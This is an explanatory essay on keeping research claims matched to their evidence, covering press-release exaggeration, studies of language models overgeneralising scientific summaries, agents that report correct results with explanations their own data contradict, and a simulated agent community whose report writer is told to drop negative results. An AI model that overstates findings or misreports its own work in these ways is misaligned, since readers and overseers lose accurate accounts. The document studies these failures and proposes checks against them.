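A retest also needs the old model, to show whether a new result comes from the new model or from a change in the test. But companies often withdraw models, as *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) warns. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that tested fifteen models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of them were no longer available. The study's raw outputs survived, so other researchers can still check the calculations, but they can't run new tests on those ten models. If a claim will need retesting, it is safer to include at least one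 model whose weights the team can download and keep.

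## Wording a claim to match its evidence

However carefully a team tests the new learning schedule, most people will learn the result from a single sentence that someone else wrote. Each retelling can lose a condition:

| Where the claim appears | Wording | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | New schedule 61.4, old schedule 58.4, one run of each | Nothing |
| Agent's report | "The new schedule scored 3 points higher than the old one." | The single run of each, and the 39 other changes |
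| Abstract | "The new schedule improves the training of small language models." | The size of the gain, and the fact that there was only one model |
| Press release | "Researchers find a better way to train AI." | The small model, and what "better" means |
| Chatbot's summary | "Developers should switch to the new schedule." | The difference between a finding and advice |
| Later paper | "Schedules of this kind improve training." | Any sign that the claim was ever uncertain |

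Each version of a claim is close to the one before, so an editor who compares only consecutive versions will find little to correct. The editor has to compare every version with the log.

### How often the wording outruns the results

In 2019 the psychologist Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues searched the summaries of 1,149 psychology articles from 11 journals for generics. These are statements about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most", such as "introverts prefer quiet rooms". They found at least one in 89% of the articles. Generics were more common in the shortest summaries, and researchers with small samples used them about as often as those with large ones. A generic isn't always wrong, but these writers do not seem to have used them only where their evidence was strongest.

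Medical researchers often write more cautiously, but they can also slant their summaries. A 2010 study by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined reports of 72 randomised trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In 58% of the abstracts, the conclusion made the treatment look better than that result justified, for example by stressing a secondary outcome. The title did so in 18% of the reports.

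Press offices add their own exaggeration. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original health papers and the news stories that followed. About a third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When a release contained this kind of exaggeration, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, and journalists may have exaggerated some of those findings anyway. The researchers found no evidence that exaggeration won more coverage, so a university may lose little coverage by describing its results accurately.

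The last step at which a claim can be overstated is citation. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a claim about the cause of a muscle disease through 242 papers. Some authors had cited a hypothesis as fact, and later authors cited those papers, although nobody had done a new experiment in between.

### Summaries by language models

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a generic claim, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

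One abstract, for example, reported that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's version described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added "safe".

Only 20% of the 100 medical abstracts in the study had a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of them had many more, and the rate depended on the prompt:

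| Model | Simple request | Told to work step by step | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, helped in the models where they could change it.

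The study's measure is strict enough to count "coffee does not raise the rate" as broader than "coffee did not raise the rate", though a reader may see no difference between them. It measures faithfulness to the original, not whether the broader claim is true.

One news report on this study made a broader claim than the evidence supports. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison with human experts used only 600 of those summaries, covering 100 medical articles, and included no Llama model.

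Part of the exaggeration started in the paper's abstract, which describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the experts' summaries had been broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 68% of the models' summaries were broad, a little over twice the experts' rate.

Utrecht University's press release headline, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, was fair in 2025, since summaries from six of the ten models differed significantly from the original abstracts. But the headline has no date, and the leading chatbots of late 2026 are different models, so the study's rates may be too high or too low for them.

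In a later study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and models, including a newer model, how broadly scientific generics apply. Laypeople thought the claims were more generalisable than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as even more generalisable. The study tested how models interpret claims, not how they summarise them, so it doesn't show whether summaries have improved. It suggests that a scientist who writes "statins reduce heart attacks" can't rely on readers to infer the limits of the claim.

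### Right result, wrong explanation

An agent can also report a sound result but explain it wrongly, and the wrong explanation can mislead people about where else the result will hold. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) found such cases in a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. Muons or electrons passed 10 to 25 metres from the detector, and the agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times could be used to tell the two particles apart.

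Eulig already knew one good way to tell muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light in a cone, so the light it sends towards the detector arrives in a sharp burst. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. At 10 metres, 37% of a muon's light arrived within a nanosecond of the first photon, compared with 17% of an electron's.

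The 20 main runs used Claude Opus 4.6, five for each of four prompts. Eulig also ran each prompt once on Gemini 2.5 Flash and once on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A run counted as a failure of this kind if the agent's result held at the distances it gave as evidence, but the agent either gave an explanation that its own data contradicted or generalised beyond the distances that supported the claim.

| What the prompt contained | Failures, Claude | Failures, Gemini |
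|---|---|---|
| The open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question and five required steps, including a challenge to the agent's own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The good method and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two background claims, one of them false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The three agents that failed on the open question made the same mistake. They measured how much of the light arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres this was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that an electron's compact shower produces a sharper burst. But the electrons had produced about eight times as many photons. A few late photons stretched the duration of each electron event, so most of the others fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons, the difference disappeared.

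These agents honestly limited their claims to short distances, but that did not make the explanation right. The measure also worked at 10 metres, so a test on new data from that distance would have confirmed it.

An agent that corrects one error may still overlook the next. The Claude agent that failed on the last prompt had, like the other four, correctly rejected the false background claim. It then chose the spread of arrival times as its measure and said that a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.5 for electrons.

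Eulig proposes a check that moves the claim to a neighbouring condition:

1. Take the agent's explanation of its result.
2. Turn it into a prediction, with a direction, for a condition that the agent did not use when it proposed the measure.
3. Look up the data for that condition, or do one more run.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person before anyone accepts it.

The agent might explain that the new learning schedule helps because smaller steps early in training protect the model. If so, the gain should mostly vanish when the old schedule also starts with small steps. If the gain stays the same, the new schedule may still be useful, but the explanation is wrong.

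This check flagged four of the seven failures. A second check caught the other three by recomputing the result with the known good method, so it works only when someone already has the answer. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many new failures they would catch. A wrong explanation can also pass if it happens to predict correctly at the chosen condition.

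Data from the new condition can also mislead. One of the four flags came from a single run at 25 metres with 50 events per particle, and the contradiction disappeared when Eulig pooled data across runs at that distance. The extra test needs enough data to detect a failed prediction.

The sample of 20 main runs is so small that, even if it were random, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The runs also mix four prompts and cover only one physics problem, and the failure count depends on Eulig's own classification. Eulig claims that such failures exist but makes no claim about how common they are.

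### Pairing each claim with a stronger one

In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Hongmin Li breaks a claim into four parts: the hypothesis, the strength of the claim, the conditions it covers, and its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". A writer can adjust any part to fit the evidence, but may strengthen the claim only after collecting more evidence. The writer puts the permitted claim beside a stronger one that the evidence does not yet support, which Li calls a paired non-claim.

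The non-claim is useful because readers often infer a stronger claim than the one written. Li distinguishes the literal claim from the one that a title, figure or press release implies. "The new schedule raised the score of a small model" may be accurate, but if it appears above a picture of a huge data centre, readers will take it as a claim about large models.

A good non-claim identifies what a reader is likely to assume next and says that the evidence doesn't establish it. "Nobody has tested this on larger models" is useful, while "this doesn't solve machine learning" rules out something that nobody believed. A non-claim leaves open the possibility that the stronger claim is true.

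Suppose the schedule passes each gate in turn. Its label, claim and non-claim would change like this:

| Label | Permitted claim | Not yet permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | "The new schedule scored 3 points higher than the old one, with one run of each. It was the best of 40 changes, so the true gain is probably smaller." | "The new schedule improves this model." |
| Confirmed in the tested setting | "On one model with 10 million parameters, the new schedule raised the average score on new questions by 0.7 points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.2)." | "Other teams will find the same gain." |
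| Independently replicated | "Two teams with separate code and data found gains of 0.7 and 0.6 points on models of this size." | "It helps larger models." |
| Established for a stated range | "The schedule raised scores by an average of 0.4 to 0.8 points at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on the nine datasets tested." | "It will help a model with 10 billion parameters." |

The largest number in the table has the weakest label. A press officer who wants an impressive figure will be tempted to combine "two teams confirmed" with "3 points", though neither team's test found a gain that large. When a claim gets a new label, its new estimate should replace the old one everywhere.

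Li also proposes a ladder of seven levels, from a hypothesis suggested by an AI system to a finding ready for practical use. Li thinks much of the evidence from AI science systems is around the second to fourth levels, while public descriptions tend towards the top three. The ladder puts "causal mechanism" above "independent replication". This order can mislead, because the causal explanation should have its own label. Li's proposal is conceptual, and Li does not test whether non-claims change what readers believe.

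### A drug candidate tested only in cells

Li applies the method to Co-Scientist, a group of Google AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Co-Scientist suggested drugs and drug combinations that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Researchers tested selected suggestions on leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and some were active against them. A report could easily overstate this result by saying that Co-Scientist had discovered new leukaemia treatments.

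An experiment that tests a substance on cancer cells in a dish measures its effect on particular cell lines at particular doses. The claim has to name those cells and doses, because many substances, including bleach, kill cancer cells in a dish.

Next, the writer checks who chose what to test. Experts guided the work and tested only some of Co-Scientist's suggestions, so the results apply only to the drugs tested, not to its suggestions in general.

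The label then depends on how the laboratory worked. If it screened many candidates and reported the most active, the result is exploratory. If it then tested one drug on fresh cells against a pass mark it had already fixed, the result is confirmed in the tested setting, but that setting is still a dish of cells. For a hypothetical drug A that had passed such a test, the entry might read:

| | Wording |
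|---|---|
| Permitted claim | "Drug A slowed the growth of two leukaemia cell lines at the doses tested (confirmed in cells)." |
| Not yet permitted | "Drug A treats leukaemia." |
| What would have to come next | A check that patients can safely reach these doses, then tests in animals and people |

The dose check may be quick, and it can end the project early. Iniparib, the breast cancer drug that failed in phase 3, turned out not to block its supposed target at the concentrations found in the body. If drug A is already approved for another disease, doctors know something about its safety, but perhaps not at this dose or in people this ill.

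"Co-Scientist is good at finding drugs" is a separate claim and needs its own label. To test it, researchers would have to run the same laboratory test on Co-Scientist's suggestions and on drugs that experts chose without it, because a high success rate would be weak evidence for the claim if the experts' choices succeeded just as often.

### How far a sample can reach

A writer also has to decide how broadly a claim applies. In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every paper reporting an experiment include a statement of constraints on generality. In it, the researchers say which people, materials, procedures and period they expect the result to hold for, and why.

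Stating the conditions under which a result is expected to hold makes failed replications easier to interpret. If a second team follows those conditions and doesn't find the effect, that is evidence against the original claim. If the team works outside them, it may have found a limit on where the result applies. The statement is still only a prediction, so it can justify testing those conditions but not calling the result "established".

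In a paper published with replies in 2022, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni argued that most verbal claims in psychology go far beyond the statistics behind them. Researchers usually treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but not their stimuli, tasks or laboratories. Their error bars therefore apply only to the materials they used.

One of his examples is the finding that people who describe a face become worse at recognising it. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 people and got a precise estimate of the effect, but everyone watched the same video of one robber. The estimate is much less precise for faces in general.

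The same calculation applies to the schedule. Its confirmed gain of 0.7 points has a standard error of 0.27, but all 54 runs used one dataset. If the true gain varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.6, as assumed before, then the standard error of 0.7 as an estimate of the average gain on datasets of this kind is √(0.27² + 0.6²), or 0.66, and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.0. The confirmed result is sound for the tested dataset, but this interval is far too wide to support the general claim "the schedule improves training".

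The team could have spread the same 54 runs across nine datasets, with three runs of each recipe per dataset. The standard error for the broad claim would be √((2/3 + 0.6²)/9), or 0.34, so an average gain of 0.7 would have an interval from just above zero to about 1.4. Varying the conditions makes the estimate for any single dataset less precise, but it supports a more useful claim.

Lakens and two colleagues replied that there is no generalizability crisis. They argued that nobody can define the set of all possible faces, videos and procedures, so no statistical model can generalise across it. In their view, scientists instead make a bold claim, try to refute it under new conditions, and trust it more if it survives.

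This is a good defence of proposing bold claims, but not of reporting them as findings before they are tested. A team may well learn more by testing "the schedule helps every model" than by repeating a narrow claim. Labelling the bold claim as a conjecture would resolve most of the disagreement. Yarkoni's calculation is also hard to do, because a team with one dataset can't measure how much the gain varies between datasets. It can only try a plausible range of values or leave the broad claim out.

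### Keeping the label attached

People often read only a paper's title, so the title should include the conditions under which the result was found. A title such as "A new schedule raised scores in one small model: an exploratory result" is dull, but it is hard to misquote because it includes both the scope of the test and the status of the result.

A case from AI research shows how much a condition can matter. A language model can pick up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from another model by training on unrelated data like strings of digits. A group of AI agents found that this transfer was strongest at medium values of rank, a setting that controls how much LoRA, a common retraining method, can change the model. Human researchers reported the same pattern at about the same time in "Subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact". In later work, the pattern disappeared when the researcher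 tuned the learning rate for each rank and used enough data, and the title of that work includes both conditions.

A claim's database entry should have required fields for the label, the range, the non-claim, the review date and a link to the log. The stored sentence should also contain the label, because people and agents tend to copy the sentence without the other fields. Other entries that rely on the claim should link to it so that the database can flag them all if the claim loses its label.

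Agents that share a memory most need claims worded to match their evidence, because they reuse each other's results within hours. The agents that found the pattern in rank worked in Station, a simulated research community described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026). Six agents run experiments, publish papers in a shared archive and build on each other's work. Every 50 rounds, each agent has to review its recent work from the viewpoint of an outside expert, using a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 11.

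One of the 11 prompts is about overclaiming. It covers whether the agent read too much into its results, for example by dismissing a whole class of methods after one run, and whether it looked into the reasons for a failure before giving up. It ends with an instruction to accept the advice "humbly". An agent runs for at most 150 rounds, so it usually does about three reviews. If all 11 prompts are equally likely, the agent has about a 25% chance of getting this one, though every review also includes a shorter instruction to be critical of all claims.

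Du and Chung did not test whether the prompt reduces overclaiming. On one task, they removed all the reviews together with a supervising agent that discouraged changes of direction. The share of a published paper's findings that the agents rediscovered fell from 76% to 58%. This suggests that the two features together help agents make discoveries, but it doesn't measure how accurately the agents describe them.

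Station's last step may also undo some of the caution. A separate agent writes the final report and is told to leave out the internal reference numbers of experiments and papers. It must distinguish uncertain claims from well-supported ones, but also present the strongest findings "confidently without unnecessary hedging". It may omit negative results that aren't important to the main story. Outside readers don't need the reference numbers, but nobody can easily trace a sentence back to its experiment without them, so the report could keep them in an appendix.

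Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Asking for accuracy backfired in most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in repairing AI-written papers whose parts did not fit together, such as claims with no argument leading up to them. Telling a model which patterns to avoid improved its scores on those patterns but not the reasoning. Checking each edit against the original manuscript and the experiment records worked better. The study measured how well the reasoning connected, not overclaiming, but the same kind of check would work for labels.

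Before a summary enters the shared memory, a program can look up every claim it mentions and reject the summary if a label or range is missing. The program won't detect a sentence that keeps the label but implies more than the evidence supports, so a person should read a sample of the summaries.

A team can also measure how many labels agents drop when they repeatedly summarise claims. It has agents summarise 100 labelled claims, has other agents summarise the summaries, and counts the labels that remain after five rounds. If each round keeps 90% of them, about 59 will be left. In that case, agents should copy the stored sentence word for word instead of rewriting it.
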